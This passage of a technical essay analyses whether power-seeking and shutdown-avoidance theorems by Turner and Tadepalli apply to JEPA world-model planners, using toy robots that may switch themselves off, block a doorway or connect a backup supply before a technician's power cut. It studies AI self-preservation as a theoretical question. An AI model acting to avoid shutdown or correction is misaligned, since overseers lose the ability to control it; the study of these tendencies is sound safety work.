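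B can have more options than A and still fail these conditions. Suppose the cleaning robot's wheels slip, so that whichever room it aims for, it ends up in the other one three times in ten. It can then choose Off for certain, a 70/30 gamble favoring the Kitchen, or a 70/30 gamble favoring the Study. Swapping the labels of Off and the Kitchen turns Off into "the Kitchen for certain", which the robot can no longer choose. If the three outcomes score 10, 9 and 0 in some order, the robot switches itself off when Off scores 10, and also when Off scores 9, because the better gamble is then worth only 7. Four of the six possible objectives therefore favor Off, although the robot has two other options. The condition on C rules out a similar problem with options outside A and B, such as a third route that leads to the Kitchen half the time and to a garage otherwise.

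These conditions on the options are easier to meet in some JEPA planners than in the physical world. Most JEPA world models are deterministic and the RoboJEPA planner scores only the last predicted state, so each option inside the model is a single final state, reached with certainty. Any two final states can be swapped without changing the set of options, provided that objectives may score final states freely. Lee and Choi's planner scores every predicted state, so its options are whole paths, and shutdown fails the copy condition for the same reason as in Proposition 6.9. These checks follow from the published definitions, but neither paper on the theorems includes them.

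The requirement that selection depend only on scores is harder for a planner to meet.

### A search 1,000 steps deep

The published result closest to a planner concerns Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Turner and Tadepalli consider a procedure that scores every possible screen, picks a screen with the highest score among those it could reach at step 1,000, and plays so as to reach it. In principle, an exhaustive tree search could do this. The procedure has a fixed horizon and scores only the last observation, much as RoboJEPA does with a horizon of five actions. Unlike RoboJEPA, it has a perfect model of the game, searches every option and never replans.

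Far more screens can be reached only by leaving the first room than can be reached without leaving it, because the rest of the level adds rooms, point totals and combinations of items. The larger set therefore contains many copies of the smaller one, and the guaranteed ratio n is the size of the larger set divided by the size of the smaller, rounded down. A player can also leave, return and end on a screen that was reachable without leaving. This only adds to the cases in which the player leaves, so the tendency to leave still holds.

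An objective that scores every screen separately looks like random noise to a person, so Turner and Tadepalli repeat the analysis for objectives that only assign values to the four kinds of item. In the first room, the player can end up with the key or with nothing. A player who leaves can also end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. For positive item values, at least three times as many assignments in each orbit favor leaving as favor staying. They argue this from a map of the game, without running the search.

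The argument also assumes that the procedure can reach the outcomes its objective favors. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015 that learned to play many Atari games, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and so never picked up the first key. If only items earn reward, DQN receives no reward during training whatever the items are worth, so swapping the key's value with the sword's does not change its training. The trained agent stays in the first room under every such objective. Permuting the item values therefore cannot redirect it, and DQN is not retargetable in this game.

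If all items have different positive values, an algorithm that could explore three more rooms would stay in the first room only when the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping those two values would then send it out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect powerful planning algorithms to be retargetable in the same way, insofar as they reliably find high-scoring combinations of items. Whether this holds for the planners in use depends mostly on how reliably they find such combinations.

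### Drawing plans instead of outcomes

The best-of-k rule in Proposition A.11 draws outcomes with equal probability. A sampling planner draws action sequences, and many sequences lead to some outcomes while very few lead to others. Turner and Tadepalli note this difference themselves when they compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination.

A calculation that is not in their paper shows how much it matters. Suppose the cleaning robot has four actions and plans five steps ahead, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible plans. One of the actions at the Dock is the switch, and the 256 plans that begin with it all end in Off. Only one plan ends in the Kitchen and one in the Study. The other 766 plans leave the robot in the Hall, which always scores −1. Off, the Kitchen and the Study have the scores 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order, which gives six objectives, as in Pac-Man.

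If the planner draws 512 plans at random, about 128 of them end in Off. The chance that at least one of the 512 is the Kitchen's sequence is 1 − (1023/1024)⁵¹², or about 39%. So when the Kitchen scores 1 and Off scores 0.5, the planner still switches the robot off 61% of the time. The planner chooses a room more often than Off only under the two objectives that give Off the lowest score, because the chance of drawing a plan that reaches at least one of the two rooms is 63%.

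| Procedure | Objectives that favor a room, out of six |
|---|---|
| Exact search of all 1,024 plans | 4 |
| One outcome drawn uniformly (best of k with k = 1) | 6 |
| Best of 300 random plans | 0 |
| Best of 512 random plans | 2 |
| Best of 1,024 random plans | 4 |

At 512 samples, four objectives favor Off and only two favor a room, so the planner is not retargetable from Off to the rooms. The number favoring a room rises from 0 to 2 at 355 samples and from 2 to 4 at 710, when the chance of finding any particular room passes one half. This fits a conjecture by Turner and Tadepalli that if a procedure converges to one with such a tendency as it runs longer, it will usually show the tendency after some finite time. That time depends on the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten steps instead of five, and still only one sequence reaching each room, the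 planner would need about 727,000 samples instead of 710.

Sampling can also strengthen the tendency. Suppose Off requires one exact sequence, because the robot has to maneuver to a button on the wall, and each room is easy to reach. Then 512 samples miss Off 61% of the time even when it has the top score, so the planner is more likely to end in a room under all six objectives. The effect of random search on shutdown therefore depends on whether shutting down or avoiding shutdown takes precision. Most random plans end in shutdown if a person will switch the robot off unless it does something specific to prevent that, but almost none do if the robot has to switch itself off by a delicate movement.

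For quantilizing with such unequal chances, Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result holds if every outcome in B is at least as likely as any outcome in A. In the original example the opposite is true, since a random plan ends in Off with probability 1/4 and in the Kitchen with probability 1/1024.

The best-of-k rule fits exactly if each of the 1,024 plans is treated as a separate outcome, because sampling plans uniformly then samples outcomes uniformly. The 768 plans that leave the Dock contain three copies of the 256 that do not, one for each of the other first actions, so at least three times as many objectives favor leaving than staying. But these objectives would have to score two plans differently even if both end in Off, which a planner that scores predicted states cannot do. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as both less worrying and less useful than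 retargetability over final outcomes. It can even work against survival. If going down a ladder is the only way to survive and four other moves are possible, a procedure that is retargetable only over its next move tends to choose one of the four fatal moves.

Random sampling has also failed in an experiment, not just with invented robots. In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested planners for H-JEPA, the stacked world models of Zhang and colleagues, on Push-T, a simulated task where the planner must push a T-shaped block into a target position. When the top level drew 32 random plans and took the one with the lowest predicted cost, it succeeded in 0 of 150 tasks. The goal differed from task to task, but the random plans almost never included one that would reach it.

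### Repeated sampling and exponential weights

The cross-entropy method samples plans in rounds, which helps if plans that come closer to the goal score better. With a cost such as distance to a goal image, a plan that moves the gripper halfway to the cup usually does score better, so later rounds get closer to the cup. In the example's Hall, every plan that misses a room scores −1, so those plans give later rounds no guidance.

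There, later rounds can lose the best plan. Suppose the Kitchen scores 1 and Off scores 0.5, and the first 512 plans include the Kitchen's sequence once. The planner keeps the best 20 plans, and the other 19 are Off plans. If it then draws each action according to how often it occurs in those 20, it has only about a 16% chance of finding the Kitchen's sequence again in the second round. A planner that kept the best plan from every round would not lose it, and its final choice would be closer to the theorem's best-of-k rule. RoboJEPA instead returns the mean of the good plans.

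Among world models for control, Li and colleagues list the cross-entropy method as the planner for DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel, and exponential weighting (MPPI) as the planner for PLDM. MPPI resembles Boltzmann rationality, since both weight an option by an exponential of its score. But Boltzmann rationality in Proposition A.11 gives each outcome one weight, while MPPI gives one to each sampled plan. If the robot weighted all 1,024 plans, the total for Off would be 256 × e^(0.5/T) and the total for the Kitchen would be e^(1/T). The Kitchen's total is larger only if T is below about 0.09. Between about 0.09 and 0.18, two of the six objectives favor a room, and above that none does. With one weight per outcome, at least four of the six favor a room at every temperature.

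MPPI also averages the sampled plans, so the plan it carries out may lead to an outcome that none of them would reach. If half the good plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average runs into it. On Push-T, Li and colleagues found that carrying out the mean of 32 plans proposed by a trained network succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 48% for carrying out the plan with the lowest predicted cost. MPPI gives better plans more weight, so its averaging should usually do less harm, particularly at low temperatures. Still, the seven rules in the proposition all select one option, so they don't include a rule that blends options. One could test such a planner for retargetability directly by changing its objective and recording where the robot ends up, but Theorem A.13 does not guarantee the result.

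### Gradient descent

The result of gradient descent depends on the plan it starts from and on the shape of the cost function between that plan and the outcomes. Two outcomes with the same score can therefore have very different chances of being selected, so Theorem A.13 does not cover gradient descent.

The standard H-JEPA planner starts from many random plans to reduce this problem. On the two-level version of Push-T, it uses 400 starting plans at the top level and 50 at the bottom, and adjusts them for 30 to 90 iterations. If, for example, 1% of starting points led to a particular outcome when that outcome scored highest, 50 starts would find it about 39% of the time and 400 starts would find it 98% of the time. In the three-outcome example, 400 starts would be enough for the planner to favor a room under the objectives that score Off second, but 50 would not. Retargetability depends on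 the share of starting points that lead to each outcome, and nobody appears to have measured this for outcomes such as shutdown.

There is evidence that these planners get stuck. In FourRoom, where an agent must go through doorways to reach a goal, Li and colleagues show an episode in which gradient descent stops at the first interior wall. Over 150 tasks with two-level models, gradient descent reached the goal 83% of the time. A version of their own planner reached it every time with the same world models, so for some goals gradient descent had failed to find a route that the model could represent.

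### Learned proposals

Li and colleagues replace most of this search with trained networks, which they call proposers. At the top level, a proposer produces 32 candidate plans from the current state and the goal. At each lower level, another proposer produces 16. The planner adds one more candidate, which is a plan of zero actions at the lower levels and the rest of the previous plan at the top level. The world model predicts where each candidate leads, and the planner picks the one with the lowest cost.

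The last step is a best-of-k rule, but the k candidates are drawn far from uniformly. Li and colleagues train each proposer to produce plans with a low predicted cost and to produce at least one candidate close to what the recorded robot or simulated agent did. The second objective keeps proposals near familiar behavior. When the researchers removed it at the top level, the planner's first action strayed much further from the recorded one (a mean squared error of 3.14 instead of 1.25). Success fell from 48% to 43%, which is not a statistically significant difference over 150 tasks.

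The proposer takes the goal as an input, so a new goal changes both the candidates and the choice among them. Success rates across many different goals are therefore a rough measure of retargetability within the range of goals tested. With two-level models, the planner with a transformer on top reached 100% of goals in FourRoom and 65% in Push-T. With four levels on Push-T, it reached about 1%, and the gradient-descent planner did no better. The top level of the four-level model plans in strides of 40 steps, half the length of an episode, which is too coarse for pushing a block. Like DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, the four-level planners fail to reach the outcomes needed to satisfy a new objective.

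The success rates do not measure how a proposer would handle goals unlike any in its recordings. Li and colleagues train the top-level proposer on goals taken from later frames of the same recordings, so an outcome that no recording contains is unlikely to be among its 32 candidates. If no recording shows a robot blocking access to its switch, the planner would probably not propose that, even if its objective rewarded it. Like the random sampler, it would then not be retargetable toward that outcome because its candidates would omit it, though here the omission would come from the training data.

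### Objectives that the procedure uses

In one respect, an explicit planner fits the theorem better than the trained agents Turner and Tadepalli mainly had in mind. When a policy is trained by reinforcement learning, the objective θ is an input to the training process, so retargetability is a property of that process. Testing it requires retraining with a permuted reward function and comparing the results. The theorem describes which policies training tends to produce under different rewards, and doesn't imply that a given policy is pursuing its reward.

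A trained agent may not optimize the reward it was trained on. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training does not generally produce reward optimizers, which it defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would rather get the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. Turner's reason is that reward changes a network's parameters during training and need not become something the network aims for. A note added in 2023 limits the analysis to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy network directly and do not plan with a model. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge the problem and speculate that highly capable trained agents may come to pursue internal goals, and that different reward functions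 would instill different goals.

A planner such as RoboJEPA picks its actions by their predicted cost, so replacing the goal photograph changes how it ranks plans in the next cycle, without any retraining. The objective θ in the theorem therefore corresponds to something a person can identify and replace. Researchers can test retargetability on the finished system by permuting goals and recording the outcomes.

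Learned components weaken this advantage. A terminal value function, for example, may not match the objective it was meant to serve. Li and colleagues' planner uses the cost function to choose among 32 candidates, as the theorem's premise requires, but a trained network proposes those candidates. A new goal always changes how the planner ranks them, though whether any of them leads to that goal depends on what the network learned.

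## What counts as an option within a finite planning horizon

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem compares sets of outcomes but leaves open what an outcome is. They mention a visit to a state, a whole trajectory and the receipt of a physical item as possibilities. The theorem can therefore apply to planners that look only H steps ahead. If a planner makes a single decision, scores only the last simulated state and has no estimate of what happens after step H, its outcomes are the states it can reach in exactly H steps, and its objective assigns a score to each.

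If the model is deterministic, any two of these states can swap scores, and Theorem A.13 covers every selection rule that depends only on the scores. If three final states require going left and twelve require going right, then in every orbit at least four times as many objectives favor the right as the left. No paper states this explicitly for short-horizon planners, though the 1,000-step search in Montezuma's Revenge is one instance.

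A finite horizon therefore doesn't formally prevent the theorem from applying, but it changes which options count, and this can matter a great deal.

### A fork with two rooms on one side and eight on the other

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Left leads to a junction and then to two rooms, and the robot can never leave a room once it is inside. Right leads through three corridor cells, one after another, to eight such rooms. The robot has to keep moving until it reaches a room. Every cell and room has an independent random score, uniform between 0 and 1, and the planner heads for the highest score among the states it can reach at step H. (The example and its numbers are not from the literature.)

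| H | Left, at step H | Right, at step H | Chance that right is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the junction | first corridor cell | 1/2 |
| 2 | two rooms | second corridor cell | 1/3 |
| 3 | two rooms | third corridor cell | 1/3 |
| 4 or more | two rooms | eight rooms | 4/5 |

Each state in a row is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability that the highest-scoring state lies to the right is the fraction of states that do. That fraction is one in three at H = 2 and eight in ten at H = 4. The probabilities are the same for any continuous distribution of scores, as long as the scores are independent and identically distributed. The theorem also guarantees that, in every orbit, at least twice as many objectives favor left as favor right at H = 2 and H = 3, and at least four times as many favor right as favor left from H = 4 on.

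A short planning horizon can remove or even reverse the tendency to keep options open, because the planner overlooks options beyond the horizon. At H = 1, there is no tendency in either direction. At H = 2 and H = 3, under most objectives the robot irreversibly enters the part of the building with a quarter as many rooms, because that part branches sooner.

A short horizon weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown but does not reverse it. A robot that switches itself off is in the same state at every later step, so shutdown counts as one final state however long the horizon is. As long as at least one other final state is available, at least as many objectives favor staying on as favor shutting down. For the cleaning robot at its Dock, with random scores, staying on is best with probability 1/2 at H = 1, when the only alternative to Off is the Hall, and 2/3 at H = 2, when the Kitchen and the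 Study come within reach.

This holds only if the objective gives every way of being switched off the same score. An objective based on a goal photograph may well score a robot that is off at its Dock differently from one that is off on the stairs. There are then several shutdown outcomes, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, and at a short horizon they can outnumber the alternatives.

### Scoring the last state or the whole path

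RoboJEPA scores only the last predicted state. Other planners add up costs along the way, and this changes the result. If the robot at the fork adds up the scores of all H states it passes through, direct calculation gives these probabilities that right is best:

| H | Last state only | Sum over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 33% | 32% |
| 4 | 80% | 43% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% |
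| 10 | 80% | 65% |

At H = 4, a robot that goes left collects one cell averaging 1/2, then its better room three times, averaging 2/3 each time. A robot that goes right collects three corridor cells averaging 1/2 each, then spends one step in the best of eight rooms, averaging 8/9. The average total is 2.50 for left and 2.39 for right. As H grows, the time in the corridor matters less, and the probability of going right approaches 80%. With summed costs, the reversal therefore lasts longer and the preference for the larger branch builds up slowly. Lee and Choi's planner mixes the two rules, putting about half of the weight on the last state.

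Summing also removes the guarantee, because no relabeling turns a path that visits the junction once and then one room three times into a path that visits four different places once each. At H = 4, the answer then depends on the kind of objective. If one of the 14 cells and rooms scores 1 and the rest score 0, 11 of the 14 possible objectives favor right and 3 favor left. If one scores 0 and the rest score 1, only 1 objective favors right, 3 favor left, and 10 are indifferent.

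Discounted sums have the same weakness. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), an early version of the paper on optimal policies, gives an environment in which two actions are equally likely to be optimal if scores are uniformly distributed. If high scores are more common than low ones, one action is more likely to be optimal than the other.

### A cut-off is not a discount rate

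Researchers often use the word "horizon" for both a discount factor and a planning cut-off. Lefebvre and Durand, in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, treat the discount factor as the setting that determines how far ahead an agent plans, and find support for the idea that a shorter horizon can help, especially when the agent observes only part of its situation. But the discounting agent in the theorems gives distant steps less weight, while a planner with a cut-off of H = 5 gives step 6 no weight.

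The two can lead to similar results. An agent that discounts also loses interest in options it has to wait for, and Turner proves a formula for how much. If a state leads through a corridor of ℓ steps without any choices, its POWER is a weighted average:

POWER(start) = (1 − γ^ℓ) × average score + γ^ℓ × POWER(end)

In Turner's example, one state offers two permanent options immediately, and another offers three after a one-step wait. With uniform scores, the state with the wait has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3. The same formula applies to the fork. The junction has POWER 2/3, and the first corridor cell has (1 − γ²)/2 + 8γ²/9, which is larger when γ is above about 0.65. An optimal agent at the fork goes right for 44% of random objectives at γ = 0.5, 67% at γ = 0.9, and close to 80% as γ approaches 1. Discounting can also reverse the tendency, but the reversal at γ = 0.5 is much milder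 than with a cut-off at H = 2 or 3.

The difference is clearer for objectives with extreme scores. Suppose one of the eight rooms on the right scores 1,000 and everything else scores between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, the discounted value of going right is at least 125 and the value of going left is at most 1, so the discounting agent goes right. That room's score has no effect on a planner with H = 3, however high it is.

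As a discounting agent becomes more far-sighted, its set of optimal policies also eventually stops changing, as David Blackwell proved in 1962 for any reward function in a finite MDP. A planner that scores only the last state may keep switching as H grows. Suppose that left leads to a pair of cells, scoring 1 and 0, that the robot has to alternate between, and right leads to a room that scores 0.5. The planner goes left when H is odd and right when H is even, while a discounting agent goes left at every γ below 1. So we can't predict what a planner with a given H will do by picking a discount rate that seems about equally short-sighted.

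### POWER on a map

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed how POWER changes with the discount rate in gridworlds, where an agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighboring one. Harris sampled reward functions with each cell's score drawn independently from a uniform distribution, found the optimal policy for each function, and averaged the resulting values.

On a maze with γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends. It was about the same at every junction, regardless of location. This follows from the definition, because when γ is close to 0, POWER is the average of the best score one step away. That average is about 2/3 in a dead end (stay or turn back), 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a junction of three paths.

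At γ = 0.99, POWER was instead highest at a few cells near the center of the maze, because an agent there is close to every other cell. From one junction the agent needed at least 10 steps to reach the far corner, but from a more central junction it could reach any cell within 7. Harris found the same shift from local junctions to global centers on an irregular map of 220 cells.

In Harris's animation of this shift, the colors run from the lowest to the highest value in each frame. They therefore don't show how large the differences are, and they are not evidence that far-sighted agents care more about getting to powerful places. Under Turner and colleagues' bound, neighboring cells differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, while a dead end and a three-way junction differ by about 0.13 at γ = 0.01.

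A cut-off produces yet another pattern. On an open three-by-three grid, a planner that scores the last state can choose among 3 cells from a corner and 5 from the center at H = 1, and among 6 and 9 at H = 2. From H = 4 on, it can reach all nine cells from anywhere, so its position makes no difference. Harris's agents, short-sighted or not, solve the whole map exactly. At γ = 0.01 they resemble a planner with H = 1, since nearly all the weight is on the next step, but the results at γ = 0.99 do not correspond to any cut-off.

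Harris also put two agents on one map, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI. When Harris prevented them from occupying the same cell, short-sighted agents became more aligned in which positions were useful to them, and far-sighted agents became more opposed. Across the series of experiments, agents whose final goals did not conflict still tended to compete over useful positions. Harris regards this as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. However, the agents had random objectives and optimal policies, so it is evidence about what the definitions imply, not about how trained systems behave.

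### Decision trees that end

The closest formal match to one H-step decision is the finite decision tree, which Tarsney (2025) uses instead of an MDP in the philosophy paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* At choice nodes the agent picks a branch, and at chance nodes each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in a final outcome, and only final outcomes have utility. Unrolling a planner's model for H steps gives such a tree, with the states at step H as the outcomes. If the model is deterministic, the tree has no chance nodes.

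Tarsney's agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is random in a weak sense. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a function more or less likely, no region of possible functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney assumes nothing else about the distribution. An instrumental goal is then a ranking of situations, and it can be convergent in three strengths. In a choice between two situations, a random agent may be

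- at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one (weak convergence);
- more likely to choose it (strict convergence);
- practically certain to choose it, with probability 1 (absolute convergence).

Each has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

Whether power is convergent depends on what it means to have more of it. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, preferring the first situation is strictly convergent. If its set also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, preferring it is absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might expand the set this way, since they can raise the chance of success for any goal. An agent in this position would accept a small risk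 of a bad outcome to get the extra power.

A planner with a deterministic model never meets the condition for that strongest result. This follows from Tarsney's definitions, though the paper does not discuss such planners. Each plan leads to one final state with certainty, which makes it an extreme point of the set of all lotteries. No set of lotteries can extend beyond that point in every direction, because no lottery gives an outcome a probability above 1. Such a planner also can't represent the small risk.

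The condition for strict convergence is easier to meet. Suppose the cleaning robot carries its off switch and scores only the last state, at step 2. If it goes to the Hall first, it can end in Off, the Kitchen or the Study, whereas switching off at once leaves only Off. With random scores, going to the Hall is strictly better for two thirds of objectives. For the remaining third, switching off at once and switching off later score the same.

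Most choices involve giving something up, so Tarsney also compares sets of lotteries after relabeling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. Under this comparison, a situation has at least as much power as another if it contains a relabeled copy of the other's lotteries. Power in this sense is only weakly convergent, and Tarsney's counterexample shows why extra options may be useless. Going up gives outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries. One swaps the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2, and the other shifts even more probability to outcome 2. Going down offers more lotteries, but an agent does so only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which is as likely as the opposite preference. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

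This cannot happen when transitions are deterministic. Each additional final state is best for some objectives, so the eight rooms at the fork give a strict advantage at H = 4.

### Choices that power does not rank

Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can be convergent, even weakly. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the rest are equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Suppose there are ten outcomes. An agent that scores one outcome 0 and the rest 1, which Tarsney calls easy to please, gets an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 11/12 in the second. An agent that scores one outcome 1 and the rest 0, which Tarsney calls hard to please, gets 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Which situation a random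 agent prefers depends on how common each kind of agent is, which symmetry alone does not determine.

The fork with summed scores at H = 4 is another such case, since objectives that are easy to satisfy mostly favor left there and those that are hard to satisfy mostly favor right. But a planner that scores only the last state in a deterministic model does not have this problem. Its situations differ only in which final states they make available, and one can rank them by the number of those states. Tarsney's limit on prediction therefore applies to planners that sum costs or whose models include chance, but not to this simplest kind.

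Tarsney concludes that power is in some sense a convergent instrumental goal, but that this may predict little about real agents, because their options often cannot be ranked by power. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other situation for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive because expected utility varies continuously with the available lotteries. Tarsney expects most agents to find near-absolute power tempting, unless they can already expect a very good result without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. The theory would predict much less where many agents compete and none can hope for anything close to absolute power.

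A planner's cut-off at horizon H also limits its incentive to seek power. Power that takes k steps to acquire affects the choice only if H is greater than k, because the planner also needs time to use it. At the fork, the eight rooms do not affect the choice at H = 3, and adding more rooms would not change this.

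## What re-planning and learned value functions change

The fork and the decision trees describe a single choice. A receding-horizon planner makes a new plan at every step and executes only the plan's first action. If the search is exact and ties are broken consistently, the resulting actions follow a policy in the theorems' sense. That policy may not be optimal in the long run, even if every plan is optimal over its H steps.

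### A project that pays off too late

Suppose a machine can idle, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or build a workshop, which gives no reward for three steps and 3 per step after that. (This example and the others about switches and deadlines are not from the literature.) Its planner chooses the option with the larger total reward over the next H steps. With H = 4, idling is worth 4 and building is worth 3, so the machine idles. When it re-plans one step later, the comparison is the same, so it never builds. With H = 5, idling is worth 5 and building is worth 6, so it builds immediately. After 100 steps, the machine has earned 100 with H = 4 and 291 with H = 5.

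If idling gives a reward of a per step, building takes k steps without reward, and the workshop then gives b per step, the planner builds only if its horizon H is greater than kb/(b − a). That threshold is 4.5 here, and it would be 9 if the workshop gave 1.5 per step. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. An agent with an infinite horizon and discount factor γ builds this workshop whenever γ is above about 0.69.

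The workshop could stand for computing power, a spare battery or anything else that helps with many objectives but takes time to acquire. A planner with a short horizon never starts acquiring such things, but the horizon only blocks the first step. If somebody else completes one step of the workshop, the planner with H = 4 compares 4 with 6 and finishes building it. The same happens if a crude search takes the first step by mistake.

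### Plans that are always postponed

Re-planning can also produce behavior that no single plan contains. In an example from *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), an agent with H = 2 can move right or up. It plans to move right now and up at the next step, for a reward of 2/3. After moving right, it plans again and the same plan is best, so it moves right forever and earns nothing.

The plan fails because it includes later actions that the agent will not take. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes this kind of inconsistency to the agent wrongly anticipating its own actions. A horizon that slides forward with the agent can cause it, but a fixed end date and the geometric discounting used in the theorems do not. In the simulations of *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), an agent with hyperbolic discounting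 planned at every step to take a small immediate reward once more and then leave for a larger one. The agent, which the paper describes as "eternally procrastinating", never left.

*Time Consistent Discounting* adds that serious cases seem rare among game-playing agents, presumably because few games have this reward structure. Planners that score only the last predicted state are prone to a milder version. With H = 5, the machine could start building now or idle for one step first, and both plans end in a state with a reward of 3, so the cost function doesn't favor starting now. RoboJEPA scores plans this way, but it also uses the remaining actions from its previous plan as the first guess for the next one, which makes it more likely to carry out what it planned.

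*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) suggests that an advanced system with such preferences might try to constrain its future self. To do that, the system would need to model its later self planning again and choosing differently. The planners described here simulate their later actions as if those were already settled, so the conflict never appears in the simulation and they have no reason to prevent it.

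### A switch that is always within reach

Suppose a robot carries its own off switch, can wait anywhere, has an exact model and scores only the last state of each plan. Re-planning then never changes its decision from staying on to switching off. The robot heads for the best state it can reach within H steps. After one step that state is still within reach, so the best available score never falls. If that score starts higher than the score for Off, it stays higher.

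The reverse change is possible. If Off has the highest score within reach and H is at least 2, switching off now ties with switching off later. A planner that broke the tie in favor of later would never switch off, even though every plan ended in Off. A planner that broke ties at random would usually switch off after a few steps, unless it found a better state first. In this setting, re-planning can only strengthen the tendency to avoid shutdown.

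The result is very different if the robot cannot wait. Suppose it patrols a ring of nine cells with H = 1, and at each step must either move to the next cell or switch off. The scores of the nine cells and Off are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a single decision, the robot prefers Off for half of the objectives. But it completes a full round only if Off scores lower than all nine cells, which happens for one objective in ten. A far-sighted agent would compare Off with the average of the nine cells and switch off for half of the objectives. Here, the short horizon and repeated decisions together make shutdown much more likely.

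### A shutdown with a deadline

Now suppose a technician will cut the robot's power in D steps, and the robot can prevent this by taking p steps to connect a second supply. The state includes a clock, so the model can predict the cut. The cut first affects a plan's score when it is about H steps away, so the robot can prevent the cut only if p is at most about H.

Suppose the power cut comes at step D = 100 and connecting the second supply takes p = 20 steps. A robot with H = 5 has to start by step 80, but the cut does not appear in its simulations until about step 95. The threshold on H does not depend on D, so notice of the cut more than five steps ahead does not help this planner. With H = 25 and a score for the last state only, the cut appears in time. The robot then connects the second supply if its objective scores being on above being off and the search finds the right 20 actions.

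A planner that adds up scores needs an even longer horizon to prepare. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it works, and nothing while it prepares or after the cut. At the last moment when it can still prepare in time, 20 steps before the cut, ignoring the cut earns 20 and preparing earns H − 20. So it prepares only if H is greater than 40, or 2p in general, where p is the number of steps preparation takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds a related effect in agents that have a limited budget and must survive to keep earning. Short horizons make them risk-seeking, and longer ones make them risk-neutral or risk-averse. In one example, the agent stops choosing a risky action at a horizon between 100 and 200 steps.

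This argument rules out long preparations whose only benefit is preventing a shutdown beyond the horizon. A planner with H = 5 and no terminal value function will not spend 20 steps on a second power supply for that purpose. It can still react quickly. If a person is walking toward the switch and the robot can block the doorway in two steps, H = 5 is long enough. It can also complete a long preparation that it began for other reasons. A robot that has already done 15 of the 20 steps as part of its normal work has only five left, which fit within its horizon. It may even do all 20 steps if each one raises the score by itself, as it would if the objective rewarded stored energy.

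### Adding a terminal value function

A terminal value function removes the limit in principle. The planner then scores a plan by

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V̂(s_H),

where V̂ estimates how much reward the machine will collect after step H. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, give an identity that shows what this achieves. The first action of an H-step plan is the same action that a one-step planner would choose if it scored the next state by the best (H−1)-step plan from there, including V̂ at the end. If V̂ is the exact optimal value V*, planning from it just returns V* again. A policy that looks one step ahead with V* is optimal, so the planner is optimal for the unlimited future at every H, including H = 1.

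In the workshop example with γ = 0.9, the optimal value before building is 21.87. A planner with H = 1 starts to build, because building is worth 0.9 × 24.3 = 21.87 and idling for one more step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 21.87 = 20.68. The technician's deadline no longer depends on H either. At γ = 0.99 with 20 steps left, the future is worth about 82 to a robot that prepares and about 18 to one that doesn't, and the exact value function includes this difference however short the simulation is.

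Turner and colleagues' theorems therefore apply again to a planner that adds up discounted scores, as long as its model, search and value function are all exact. Under the conditions of Corollary 6.14, such a planner avoids shutdown for most objectives when γ is close enough to 1. So a small H is not evidence that a system is short-sighted, since that also depends on what its terminal value function has learned.

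In practice, V̂ often estimates the value of an existing policy instead of the optimal one. Planning with it still helps, because an exact search with the exact value of a policy never does worse than that policy. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that model predictive control has much the same design as AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Both search over a limited horizon and estimate the value of the states where the search stops. AlphaZero's network can also pick moves directly, but those moves are too inaccurate to play without search.

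Alternating between planning and re-estimating the value can bring a system closer to optimal, but it is not guaranteed to converge. Efroni and colleagues prove that one natural method, which only partly evaluates each new policy before planning again, can move away from the optimal value. Updating the estimate with the values the search has already computed one step below its starting point solves this.

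### What an error in the value function costs

Let ε be the largest error of V̂ in any state, and assume an exact model and an exact search. V̂ enters a plan's score with weight γ^H, so each score is off by at most γ^H·ε. The planner can be wrong about two plans in opposite directions, so its chosen action is worse than the best one by at most 2γ^H·ε. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a single decision. A planner that searches at every step can lose that much every time, and the discounted losses add up to at most

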